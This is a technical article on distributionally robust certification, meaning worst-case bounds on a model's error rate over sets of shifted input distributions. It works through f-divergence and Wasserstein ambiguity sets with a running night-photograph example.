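# Distributionally robust certification of model performance: worst-case bounds over sets of input distributions

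## What a shift-tolerant performance guarantee says

Distributionally robust certification is a set of mathematical methods for bounding how badly a machine learning model can perform when the data it meets in use differ from its test data. The methods grew out of operations research and statistics, and researchers have applied them to neural networks since about 2017. They give an upper bound on the model's average loss that holds for every data distribution within a stated distance of the test data. A developer could use this bound to decide whether a model is fit for a new site, and an assessor might accept it as evidence that a product meets a robustness standard.

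### The assumption beneath a test score

A tester who wants to know how well a classifier works gathers inputs with known correct answers, runs the classifier on them and counts its mistakes. In the usual formalism a loss function scores each answer. The simplest one, the 0-1 loss, gives 1 to a wrong answer and 0 to a right one. Write P for the test distribution, the distribution from which the test inputs and their correct answers come. The expected loss of a model h under P is

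$$R_P(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(h(X),Y)],$$

where X is an input, Y its correct answer and ℓ the loss. With 0-1 loss this is the probability that the classifier errs on a fresh input from P, which is to say its error rate. The tester never observes that probability. The fraction of mistakes in the test set stands in for it.

The stand-in helps a buyer predict future performance only if the inputs in use also come from P. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) observe in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that essentially all empirical evaluation in machine learning rests on this assumption. To test it, they rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could, with the same image sources and labelling instructions. Every model they tried lost accuracy on the new sets, by 3 to 15 percentage points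 on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model fell from 83% to 72%. With 10,000 new images, chance could account for about one point of that drop.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later traced most of the ImageNet drop to a statistical bias in how the replication matched its images to the originals for quality, leaving about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained. This is still a concern for anyone relying on a test score, because a bias in one matching step moved the measured accuracy by several points even though a careful team was trying to reproduce the test distribution.

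Suppose a classifier's error rate in use must stay below 5%, and it gets 1% of its test inputs wrong. All of its mistakes are on photographs taken at night, which make up a tenth of the test set, and it gets 10% of those wrong. If a customer installs it at a site where half of the photographs are taken at night, its error rate there is 5%. It does not meet the requirement, although neither the classifier nor its error rate on day or night photographs has changed.

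A model's deployment distribution, Q, is the distribution of inputs and correct answers it meets in use. A difference between Q and P is a distribution shift. Reliability engineers call the deployment distribution the operational profile and have long tested conventional software against it. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to classifiers. Its reliability measure is the probability of misclassifying a random input drawn from the operational profile, which is the expected 0-1 loss under Q. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) points out that ordinary accuracy testing estimates reliability only if the test set statistically represents the operational profile.

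### The guarantee written out

At the time of testing, Q is usually unknown. Distributionally robust methods deal with this by replacing the single distribution P with an ambiguity set, a set of distributions over which the guarantee is to hold. The commonest kind contains every distribution whose distance from P is at most r, where r is the radius. The highest expected loss over all the distributions in the set is the worst-case risk. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, write the resulting guarantee in a form that fits nearly all the work in the field:

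$$\text{for every } Q \text{ with } d(Q,P)\le r:\qquad R_Q(h)\le C(r,P).$$

Here d is the chosen distance between distributions and C(r, P) is a proven upper bound on the worst-case risk. A certificate consists of this bound, its ambiguity set, its radius and its confidence level. The bound depends only on P and r, so a tester can compute it without any examples from the deployment site. The tester can therefore account for the site only through the choice of r and d. Some distances compare how probable each input is under the two distributions, while others measure how far inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other.

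Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. A classifier error is an event, so within a total variation radius of 0.035 the error rate can rise by at most 3.5 percentage points. If the test sample shows with 95% confidence that the error rate on the test distribution is at most 1.2%, the certificate would read, "With 95% confidence, the error rate is at most 4.7% on every distribution of inputs and correct answers within total variation distance 0.035 of the test distribution." That meets the 5% requirement. At radius zero, the certificate would reduce to an ordinary test result. At radius one, the largest possible total variation distance, the bound would be vacuous, because it would only limit the error rate to 100%.

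### Sampling error, shift and small perturbations

The 1.2% in that sentence allows for sampling error, the difference between the error rate measured in testing and the error rate under P. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which certifies systems that answer only when they are confident, uses an old exact method, the Clopper-Pearson bound. This is the error rate at which the probability of seeing that many mistakes or fewer is some small value, such as 5%. For 100 mistakes in 10,000 test inputs, the bound is about 1.2%. With more test data, it moves towards the true error rate under P.

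No amount of test data from P can account for distribution shift, so certificates that handle only sampling error do not cover it. Priye and colleagues list the certification distribution among the things a tester must fix before drawing the sample. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds the error rate of language models that check other models' outputs for safety. The guarantee holds as long as the monitored model's weights, system prompt, sampling method and mix of user prompts stay the same as at certification. A change that alters the certified distribution requires recomputing the guarantee.

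*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) shows how much a modest change in the prompt can raise a model's error rate. It sets a confidence threshold so that a language model errs on at most 10% of the questions it chooses to answer, then changes the prompt template. The error rate was 7.8% with a formally worded template but 20.3%, about twice the limit, with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Resetting the threshold on examples from the reasoning template lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions. The original statistics were correct, but they described the distribution of inputs before the template changed.

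Much of the literature on "certified robustness" is about a different property, robustness at single inputs. In the definition that Dong and colleagues start from, a classifier is robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every input within a small distance ε of x. Such a result covers only inputs close to one photograph and gives no information about how often photographs of that kind occur. The label also need not be correct, and Dong and colleagues remark that a classifier that outputs "dog" for every input is perfectly robust but useless. The night-time errors in the running example could all be robust in this sense, if the classifier misread every slightly altered copy of a misread photograph in the same way.

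*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) contrasts the fixed budget that single-input methods allow for each input with a Wasserstein radius, which caps the average distance that probability mass moves. An average budget of 1 lets an adversary leave nine photographs in ten unchanged and alter the tenth by 10. Capping the largest distance instead of the average gives the single-input case, and *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) proves this correspondence up to an arbitrarily small change in the radius. At the same radius, the worst-case risk is at least as high under an average budget as under a per-input budget, because the adversary has more freedom.

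### From stock-keeping to neural networks

The idea of planning against a set of distributions began with an inventory problem. In *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem*, a 1958 RAND study, the economist Herbert Scarf asked how much of an item to buy when the buyer knows only the mean and variance of future demand. He looked for the order that does best against the worst distribution with that mean and variance. *Time (in)consistency of multistage distributionally robust inventory models with moment constraints* (2013) restates his explicit solution. Except for very small orders, the worst distribution puts all its probability on two values, equally far above and below the quantity ordered. If mean demand is 100 with a standard deviation of 20 and the shop orders 115, the worst case is a demand of 90 with probability 0.8 and 140 with probability 0.2, which leaves an average of 5 units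 of demand unmet. Real demand does not behave like this, and worst-case distributions have looked similarly unrealistic ever since.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys how the field developed from there. Robust optimization, which Soyster proposed in 1973 and others revived in the late 1990s, uses no probabilities and guards against the worst single outcome in a set, while distributionally robust optimization guards against the worst distribution in a set. Until about 2010, most of these sets of distributions, called ambiguity sets, followed Scarf in fixing a few moments, such as the mean and variance. Very different distributions can share the same moments, so these sets always include implausible distributions that plentiful data could rule out. In the 2010s researchers turned to balls of distributions around the observed data, defined first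 with f-divergences, which are built from ratios of probabilities, and then with Wasserstein distances.

In much of the optimization literature, the radius of those balls accounts for uncertainty due to limited data, so it can shrink to zero as the data accumulate and the reference distribution approaches the true one. In a certificate for shift, the radius accounts for differences between deployment and testing, so it has to stay the same however large the test set becomes. The two settings can easily share formulas, but they need different methods for choosing the radius.

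Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, extended this kind of guarantee to neural networks. They began with adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes too small to notice that make a network fail. During training they shifted each example to raise the network's loss as much as possible, less a penalty for the distance moved. They then computed an upper bound on the trained network's worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball of distributions. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as usual, and the efficiency guarantees covered smooth losses and small to moderate radii.

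That paper covers both robust training and certification, which are separate tasks. Training by distributionally robust optimization searches for the parameters θ that minimize the worst-case risk, $\min_\theta \sup_Q R_Q(h_\theta)$. Certification keeps θ fixed and bounds the inner supremum for an existing model. A robustly trained model has no guarantee until somebody computes the bound, and an ordinarily trained one may turn out to have a good certificate. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, describe certification from the position of a third-party reviewer, for whom the model and the test set are both fixed. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, choose certification partly for practical reasons. They say robust training tends to give overly conservative models and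 does not scale to modern vision and language systems, whereas an evaluation method can be applied to any well-engineered model.

Certifying fixed networks of realistic size took a few more years. According to Weber and colleagues, the certificate of Sinha and colleagues is tractable only for small networks whose smoothness can be bounded, and the 0-1 loss is not smooth because it jumps from 0 to 1. Weber and colleagues' method treats the model as a black box and needs only a bounded loss. They used it to produce the first non-vacuous certificates of this kind on ImageNet.

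### What decides whether a certificate is worth having

A valid certificate can still be useless to its reader if the radius is hard to justify or interpret. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) requires that the radius be either chosen by design or estimated from samples at a stated confidence. Estimating it requires deployment data, which may not exist yet, and choosing it requires an argument that a radius of, say, 0.035 is enough for the sites in question. There is no obvious way to translate a total variation distance into a concrete change such as "more photographs at night". Li and colleagues criticise the field more broadly for choosing shifts for mathematical convenience, which are often hard to interpret.

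If the radius is too small, the real deployment falls outside the guarantee, but a generous radius makes the result less informative. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) shows both effects on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet pictures with artificial corruptions of graded severity. The methods tested output a set of candidate labels that should contain the right one with a stated frequency. The version with no allowance for shift missed that frequency in every test with corruption. Versions with a shift budget did better, but their label sets were larger and so less informative, and they all got worse as the severity grew.

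The other reason is slack, the gap between the bound and the model's actual performance. Some of it comes from the proof. Many Wasserstein certificates multiply the radius by a Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which the loss can change with the input. Chu says the global version of this constant is often conservative, and Weber and colleagues say such bounds can become vacuous for large networks. Gokavarapu and colleagues require their sensitivity bound to be sound, meaning never too low, but do not assume that it is tight.

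Even a perfect proof would leave a gap between the guaranteed bound and the actual error rate, because the deployment distribution is seldom the worst one in the set. The site with half of its photographs taken at night lies at total variation distance 0.4 from the test distribution. The classifier's worst-case error rate within that radius is 41%, and no sharper calculation can lower it, because some distribution in the set places all 40 added points of probability on inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The classifier's actual error rate at the site is 5%.

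## Bounds over distributions that reweight the test data

At the site where half of the photographs are taken at night, each night photograph counts five times as much as in testing. Each day photograph counts 0.5/0.9 times as much, or about 0.56. These factors are values of the density ratio, which is how many times more likely an input z (a photograph together with its correct answer) is under Q than under P:

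$$w(z)=\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}.$$

Anyone who knew the density ratio could work out the error rate at the site from test data alone, by weighting each test input and averaging:

$$R_Q(h)=\mathbb{E}_P[\,w(Z)\,\ell(Z)\,].$$

In the running example, every mistake is on a night photograph and has weight 5, so the 1% test error becomes 5%. Nobody knows the weights before deployment, but a tester can set a limit on how far they differ from 1 and look for the weights within that limit that give the highest loss.

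### Five ways to limit the weights

An f-divergence applies a penalty function f to each weight and averages the result over the test distribution:

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_P[\,f(w(Z))\,].$$

The function f must be convex with f(1) = 0, so the divergence is zero when Q equals P and grows as the weights spread out. Four of the five balls below limit such a divergence, and the last one caps the weights.

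- The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence has f(w) = w ln w. It equals the average of ln w over Q.
- The chi-squared divergence has f(w) = (w − 1)², the squared deviation of the weight from 1.
- Total variation distance has f(w) = |w − 1|/2, which agrees with its definition as a gap between event probabilities.
- Hellinger distance, H, is the square root of the divergence with f(w) = (√w − 1)²/2. It runs from 0 to 1, and the radius limits H itself, not its square.
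- A maximum-density-ratio ball contains every Q whose weights never exceed a cap κ.

The cap can be understood without information theory as setting a minimum subgroup size. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, study the worst loss over all subpopulations that make up at least a share α of the data. Such a subpopulation has weights of at most 1/α, so a cap of 5 covers every subgroup that makes up at least a fifth of the test population, even if no one has identified it.

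Radii are not comparable across divergences. The chi-squared penalty grows faster than the KL penalty for large weights, so a chi-squared ball of radius 0.1 lies inside the KL ball of radius 0.1 and gives a lower worst-case loss. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) describes the same effect across a family of divergences, where a steeper penalty for large weights gives a smaller ball and a less conservative bound.

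### Finding the worst distribution

The worst-case risk is the highest value of E_P[wℓ] over all weights that are non-negative, average to 1 under P and satisfy E_P[f(w)] ≤ r. Since there is one weight for every possible input, a direct search is hopeless. Duality replaces it with a search over two numbers, λ and η. *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the formula in its plainest form:

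$$\sup_{D_f(Q\|P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\inf_{\lambda>0,\;\eta}\Big\{\eta+\lambda r+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P\Big[f^*\Big(\frac{\ell-\eta}{\lambda}\Big)\Big]\Big\},\qquad f^*(s)=\sup_{t\ge 0}\{st-f(t)\}.$$

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier for the limit r on the divergence, and η is the multiplier for the constraint that the weights average to 1 under P. Once λ and η are fixed, the adversary can choose the weight w at each input separately to maximize wℓ − ηw − λf(w). The maximum is λf*((ℓ − η)/λ). Averaging this over P and adding η + λr gives the right-hand side.

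Any feasible pair of Lagrange multipliers gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk, because the penalized objective is at least as large as the risk for every distribution that satisfies the constraints. Kuhn and colleagues prove that the lowest such bound equals the worst-case risk when the radius is positive and f is continuous at 1. If a tester minimizes over the multipliers inexactly, the bound is higher than necessary but is still a valid certificate.

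For the KL divergence, minimizing over η by hand leaves a single price:

$$\sup_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\inf_{\lambda>0}\big\{\lambda r+\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\ell/\lambda}]\big\}.$$

With a 1% error rate and a radius of 0.1, λ = 1 gives a bound of 11.7%, and the best value, λ ≈ 0.463, gives 8.1%.

The worst distribution always moves weight towards inputs with high loss. Under KL, the weight of each input is proportional to exp(ℓ/λ). For a small radius, *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) derives the approximation

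$$w(z)\approx 1+\sqrt{\frac{2r}{\mathbb{V}_P[\ell]}}\,\big(\ell(z)-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]\big),$$

where V is the variance. Each input gains or loses weight in proportion to how far its loss lies from the mean, and the expected loss rises by about √(2rV). Chi-squared balls follow a rule of the same shape without any approximation. The worst case is the mean plus √(rV), as long as no weight would have to fall below zero.

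If the density ratio is capped at κ, the worst-case distribution gives weight κ to the 1/κ of inputs with the highest losses and zero weight to the rest. The worst-case expected loss is then the average loss over those inputs. This average is known in finance as conditional value at risk.

### Error rates need only two outcomes

With 0-1 loss, the adversary can reach the same worst-case error using only two weights, one for all wrongly classified inputs and one for all correctly classified ones. The proof is in the appendix of *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016). Starting from any allowed set of weights, suppose we replace the weights of the wrongly classified inputs with their average, and do the same for the correctly classified ones. The error rate under Q stays the same, because it depends only on the total weight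 of the wrong answers. The weights still average to 1. The divergence cannot rise, because f is convex, so its value at the average weight is at most the average of its values at the original weights.

Let p be the error rate under P and q the error rate under Q. The two weights must be q/p and (1 − q)/(1 − p), and the limit on the divergence becomes

$$p\,f\!\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)+(1-p)\,f\!\left(\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right)\le r.$$

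This is the divergence between two biased coins. It is zero at q = p and grows as q rises above p. The worst-case error rate is therefore the largest q that satisfies the inequality, and the bound is vacuous if q = 1 satisfies it.

The worst-case bound then has a closed formula for most of the balls. In the Hellinger row, θ is the angle whose cosine is 1 − r². The figures all assume that p is known exactly, so with a finite test set the tester must also allow for sampling error.

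| Ball and radius | Worst-case error rate q | If p = 1% | If p = 0 | Highest p that keeps q at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, 0.1 | solves q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = r | 8.1% | 0% | 0.27% |
| Chi-squared, 0.1 | p + √(r p(1 − p)) | 4.1% | 0% | 1.35% |
| Hellinger, 0.1 | sin²(arcsin √p + θ) | 5.7% | 2.0% | 0.70% |
| Total variation, 0.05 | p + r | 6.0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Density ratio, 5 | κp | 5.0% | 0% | 1.0% |

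Only the KL row needs a numerical search. At q = 8.05%, the two terms are 0.168 and −0.068, which add up to 0.1. Under the worst distribution, wrong answers have weight 8.05 and right answers 0.93.

The last column gives the reverse calculation. Requiring the error rate to stay within 5% over the whole KL ball is equivalent to requiring a test error of at most 0.27%. Kuhn and colleagues credit this equivalence to operations researchers, including Jiang and Guan in 2016, who showed that a limit on an event's worst-case probability over such a ball amounts to an ordinary limit with a rescaled threshold. For a classifier's error rate, a certificate over this kind of ball is therefore a stricter pass mark on the original test, and the radius determines how much stricter.

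The worst-case bound also depends on the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. Exchanging P and Q gives what Kuhn and colleagues call a likelihood ambiguity set, and raises the worst-case error rate at radius 0.1 from 8.1% to 12.8%. A certificate that specifies only "KL radius 0.1" is therefore ambiguous.

The five balls give different bounds for the same real shift, the site with more night photographs. For each type of ball, the table gives the site's distance from the test distribution and the worst-case error rate in a ball just large enough to include the site. The actual error rate at the site is 5%.

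| Distance | Value for the night site | Worst-case error rate at that radius |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.51 | 22.5% |
| Chi-squared | 1.78 | 14.3% |
| Hellinger | 0.325 | 28.6% |
| Total variation | 0.40 | 41% |
| Density ratio | 5 | 5% |

An error rate of 41% requires every misclassified photograph to become 41 times more common, but no photograph at the site became more than 5 times more common. The cap on the density ratio rules out such extreme weights, but the other distances allow them. In this example, the cap's 5% certificate equals the true error rate because all of the mistakes are on the photographs that became five times more common. If they had all been on day photographs, the true error rate would have been 0.56%, and the certificate would still have been 5%.

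A cap on the density ratio gives a loose bound when a very rare kind of input becomes less rare. Suppose that fog appears in one test photograph in 10,000 but in one in 100 at a new site. The density ratio for fog is 100, and with a cap of 100, a model with 1% test error gets a vacuous bound of 100%. The KL divergence of the same shift is only 0.036, because fog is still a small part of the input, and the worst-case error rate at that radius is 4.7%. Neither the cap nor the KL ball gives the tighter bound in both cases, so the choice of distance has to depend on what the tester believes about the site.

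### A bound from the mean and variance of the loss

The two-outcome argument does not work for losses that take intermediate values. The general dual does, but it requires an expectation over the whole distribution of losses. The theorem of Weber and colleagues covers any loss between 0 and a known maximum M, and it uses only the mean and variance of the loss under P. For every Q within Hellinger distance r of P,

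$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\le \mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+2C_r\sqrt{\mathbb{V}_P[\ell]}+r^2(2-r^2)\left[M-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]-\frac{\mathbb{V}_P[\ell]}{M-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]}\right],$$

with C_r = (1 − r²)√(r²(2 − r²)). A companion formula gives a lower bound, and another version of the theorem allows for a finite test set.

The proof represents each distribution as a vector in a space of functions. The vector for P is ψ_P = √p(z), the square root of its density, and the inner product of two functions is the integral of their product. Both ψ_P and ψ_Q have length 1 because densities integrate to 1, so their inner product is cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. It also equals 1 − H², where H is the Hellinger distance between P and Q, so H determines θ.

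Now let g = M − ℓ be the amount by which the loss falls short of its maximum, and let m be its mean under P. Weber and colleagues take the three functions ψ_P, ψ_Q and gψ_P and write all of their inner products into a three-by-three table, the Gram matrix. The determinant of a Gram matrix is never negative. Every entry except the inner product of ψ_Q and gψ_P depends only on P and the Hellinger distance, so the determinant is a quadratic expression in that one unknown, which must lie between the two roots. The lower root gives

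$$\langle\psi_Q,\,g\psi_P\rangle\ \ge\ m\cos\theta-\sqrt{\mathbb{V}_P[\ell]}\,\sin\theta.$$

The vector gψ_P has a component of length m along ψ_P and a component of length √V perpendicular to it. Among unit vectors at an angle θ to ψ_P, the one that tilts directly away from the perpendicular component has the smallest inner product with gψ_P.

The remaining step is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the square of that inner product is at most the mean of g under Q times its mean under P. Dividing by m gives

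$$\mathbb{E}_Q[M-\ell]\ \ge\ \frac{\big(m\cos\theta-\sqrt{\mathbb{V}_P[\ell]}\,\sin\theta\big)^2}{m},$$

and rearranging this produces the theorem. Nothing in the argument refers to the inside of the model, which is why the method works for a black box. Weber and colleagues took the idea from quantum chemistry, where Gram matrices bound the expected results of measurements.

Squaring is legitimate only while the bracket is non-negative, and so the theorem has a limit on the radius:

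$$r^2\le 1-\left[1+\frac{(M-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell])^2}{\mathbb{V}_P[\ell]}\right]^{-1/2}.$$

*Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026), which bounds the errors of recurrent neural networks on shifted inputs, compares its bound with one based on Hellinger distance. It calls the Hellinger bound's validity limit a critical limitation that restricts it to small shifts. In Weber and colleagues' theorem, however, the bracket reaches zero exactly at the limit, where the bound on the loss has already risen to M. The limit therefore excludes only shifts for which the bound would be trivial. For a 1% error rate, the limit is a Hellinger distance of 0.949, out of a maximum of 1. The more serious weakness is that the bound may be too high to be useful well before the limit.

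For 0-1 loss, M is 1, the mean is p and the variance is p(1 − p). Substituting these values turns the right-hand side of the last inequality but one into cos²(arcsin √p + θ), so the bound on the error rate is

$$\sin^2(\arcsin\sqrt p+\theta),\qquad \cos\theta=1-r^2.$$

The two-outcome argument gives the same bound. For two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q, the condition on the Hellinger distance is √(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)) ≥ 1 − r². Writing p = sin²a and q = sin²b makes the left side cos(b − a), so b can exceed a by at most θ = arccos(1 − r²). With p = 1% and r = 0.1, a is 0.1002 radians and θ is 0.1415, so q is at most sin²(a + θ), or 5.7%. The theorem gives the same figure as the sum of 1%, 2.8 points from the variance term and 1.95 points from the last term.

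So for error rates, the theorem gives the exact worst case over the ball. With graded losses it usually overstates the worst case, because the Gram-matrix and Cauchy-Schwarz steps can both hold with equality only if every input has either the maximum loss or one common lower loss.

### Inputs that the test distribution never produces

Computing the density ratio for an input with probability zero under P would mean dividing by zero. Suppose every camera in the test distribution takes colour photographs and a new site also uses infrared cameras. Whether a ball can include that site depends on how fast the penalty f grows for very large weights, as Kuhn and colleagues explain. The KL and chi-squared penalties grow faster than the weight, so placing any probability on an unseen input makes the divergence infinite. A cap on the density ratio also excludes the new site. For large weights, the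 total variation and Hellinger penalties grow only in proportion to the weight, with a slope of one half, so a ball of either type can include distributions that place some probability on unseen inputs.

This difference explains the p = 0 column in the first table. If a classifier never errs on the test distribution, its KL, chi-squared and density-ratio certificates are 0% at every radius, because those balls contain only distributions that reweight inputs the classifier gets right. These certificates are correct, but they give no information about infrared photographs. The Hellinger certificate is r²(2 − r²), or 2.0% at radius 0.1, and the total variation certificate is 5% at radius 0.05, because each ball contains a distribution that puts that much probability on unseen inputs the classifier gets wrong.

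Kuhn and colleagues note that most of the literature on total variation uses a restricted ball, which excludes every distribution with unseen inputs. The worst case over this ball jumps at zero test error. At radius 0.05, it is 0% for a classifier with a test error of exactly 0, but 5% plus one billionth for a classifier with a test error of one in a billion. A shift-tolerant guarantee for a new site should normally use the unrestricted ball, and its statement should specify which ball it uses, since "total variation radius 0.05" could describe either. In practice, no finite test can show that an error rate is exactly zero, so the allowance for sampling error makes the certificate positive under every distance.

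### Hu and colleagues' objection

For each ball in the tables, the worst-case error rate depends on the classifier only through p. A second classifier that also errs on 1% of test inputs, but equally often by day and by night, would therefore have the same certificate as the original at every radius and under all five distances. Its error rate at the night site would be 1%, compared with 5% for the original.

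Hu and colleagues proved a general form of this for f-divergences in the same paper as the two-outcome argument. If a model has a worst-case error rate below 100%, another model has a higher worst-case error rate exactly when it has a higher ordinary error rate. Ranking models by worst-case error rate therefore gives the same order as ranking them by test accuracy, except that models with a worst case of 100% all tie. A developer who chooses training settings by worst-case error rate will pick the ones that do best on the original distribution.

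They extended the result to training, where developers replace the 0-1 loss with a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy. With unlimited data and an unrestricted class of models, robust training over an f-divergence ball yields a classifier that is optimal for the original distribution. With finite data and binary classifiers, any solution that robust training reaches is also a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss function, which is more sensitive to outliers. In their experiments with linear models and a KL radius of 0.5, robust training gave a higher ordinary error rate than standard training on all eight datasets. It also did worse on five of the eight under the worst-case change in class proportions.

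They blame the freedom of the adversary, who can set the weight of every input separately and so can always pick out the mistakes one by one. Their remedy is to sort the data into groups that somebody expects to become more or less common, and to require all inputs in a group to share one weight. For the chi-squared divergence and a moderate radius, the worst-case error rate becomes

$$R_P(h)+\sqrt{r}\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_s P(s)\,(R_s(h)-R_P(h))^2},$$

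where P(s) is the share of group s and R_s the error rate within it. With day and night as the groups and a radius of 0.1, the original classifier has a worst case of 1% plus 0.316 × 3 points, or 1.9%. The classifier with evenly spread mistakes stays at 1%. Grouping has separated the two classifiers, and it has also brought the figure for the original one well below the 4.1% of the unstructured ball. The price is a narrower guarantee, because the certificate no longer covers a site where the mix of photographs changes within the night.

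In their experiments, training for the grouped worst case lowered worst-case error but raised ordinary error. On a dataset of letter images, the worst-case error rate over class proportions fell from 36.6% to 22.5%, while the ordinary error rate rose from 14.3% to 19.3%.

The objection matters more for robust training and model selection than for certification. A developer who has to show that one classifier's error stays below 5% does not need to rank classifiers, and a bound that depends only on the test error can still be valid and sufficient. But the bound is not evidence of how well that classifier handles shift, since any classifier with the same test error would get the same bound.

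Two groups of researchers have responded to the theorem by changing one of its conditions. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, prove the corresponding result for density-ratio balls, where the worst-case error rate is the smaller of 1 and the average error rate divided by α, with α = 1/κ. They point out that it holds only for deterministic classifiers. Suppose a system picks one of five models at random for each input, each model is right 90% of the time, and at least four of the five are right on every input. The system's average accuracy is still 90%, but its chance of error on any single input is at most 20%. On the worst tenth of the inputs, its error rate is 20%, compared with 100% for a single deterministic model with 90% accuracy.

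The same trick helps in the running example under some distances. If five classifiers each err on 1% of inputs and no two fail on the same input, choosing among them at random leaves the average error rate at 1% but cuts the variance of the loss from 0.0099 to 0.0019. The chi-squared certificate at radius 0.1 falls from 4.1% to 2.4%, and Weber and colleagues' bound at Hellinger radius 0.1 falls from 5.7% to 4.2%. At a density ratio of 5, the certificate stays at 5%, because the inputs on which some classifier errs make up only 5% of the total and all fit within the worst fifth. Five classifiers whose mistakes never overlap are also hard to find, as models trained on similar data tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

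Duchi and colleagues instead let only the distribution of inputs change, accepting that a worst case over inputs and answers together may only raise the weight of every misclassified example. For each input, they first average the loss over the correct answers that might go with it, so the adversary can no longer single out examples whose labels were wrong by chance. This lowers the worst case when the same input can have different correct answers, as with predictions of whether a person will reoffend. When each input has exactly one correct answer, as is nearly true of photographs with a clear label, there is nothing to average and the worst case stays the same. A tighter bound there requires assuming that the loss changes gradually between similar inputs, and therefore a measure of distance between inputs. The density ratio includes no such measure, so it treats a slightly darker copy of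 a test photograph as no closer to the original than a photograph of something else.

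## Bounds over distributions that move the inputs

Suppose the customer in the running example fits a new lens, and every photograph comes out slightly darker than in testing. None of these photographs occurs under the test distribution, so the KL and chi-squared divergences are infinite, and the total variation and Hellinger distances are at their maximum of 1. Kumar and colleagues therefore consider divergences unsuitable for such shifts. A Wasserstein distance would be small, because it measures how far the photographs have moved.

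### Distance as the cost of transport

A Wasserstein distance starts from a ground cost c(z, z′), which is a price for changing input z into input z′. A transport plan pairs inputs from P with inputs from Q and fixes how much probability travels between each pair. Formally it is a joint distribution M whose two marginals are P and Q. The distance is the average cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_c(P,Q)=\inf_{M\in\Pi(P,Q)}\mathbb{E}_{(Z,Z')\sim M}[\,c(Z,Z')\,],$$

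where Π(P, Q) is the set of all such plans. If the new lens moves each photograph by 0.3, then pairing every photograph with its own darker copy costs 0.3 on average, so the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.3. It does not matter that the darker copies had probability zero in testing.

For classifiers, the usual ground cost is the distance between the two inputs if they have the same correct label, and infinite otherwise. Darkening a photograph of a truck has a finite cost because the photograph still shows a truck. But a site with more trucks and fewer cars than the test distribution is infinitely far from it, however similar the photographs are, because some cars would have to become trucks.

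Many papers also use a distance of order p, written W_p, which averages the p-th power of the distance moved and then takes the p-th root. Moving one photograph in ten by a distance of 10 gives a W₁ of 1 and a W₂ of about 3.2. At the same radius, the order-1 ball is therefore the largest and has the highest worst-case risk. Sinha and colleagues use the squared distance without taking the root, so their radius of 0.01 corresponds to a W₂ of 0.1. Readers need to know the ground cost and order to interpret the radius of a Wasserstein certificate.

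The Wasserstein distance handles the night site badly, because the site's share of night photographs is 40 points higher than in testing. If every day photograph is at least 20 away from any night photograph, the site lies at a distance of at least 8, far more than the 0.3 for the new lens. Wasserstein balls suit shifts that change many inputs slightly, and the reweighting balls suit shifts that change how often familiar inputs occur.

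### The duality formula

A direct search for the worst distribution would have to consider every way of moving every input. As with f-divergences, duality reduces the outer part of the problem to a single number:

$$\sup_{W_c(Q,P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\inf_{\gamma\ge 0}\big\{\gamma r+\mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\gamma(Z)]\big\},\qquad \phi_\gamma(z_0)=\sup_{z}\{\ell(z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\}.$$

*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) credits results of this kind to Blanchet and Murthy and to Gao and Kleywegt. It credits Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn with showing that the problem reduces to a finite-size convex program for suitably structured losses.

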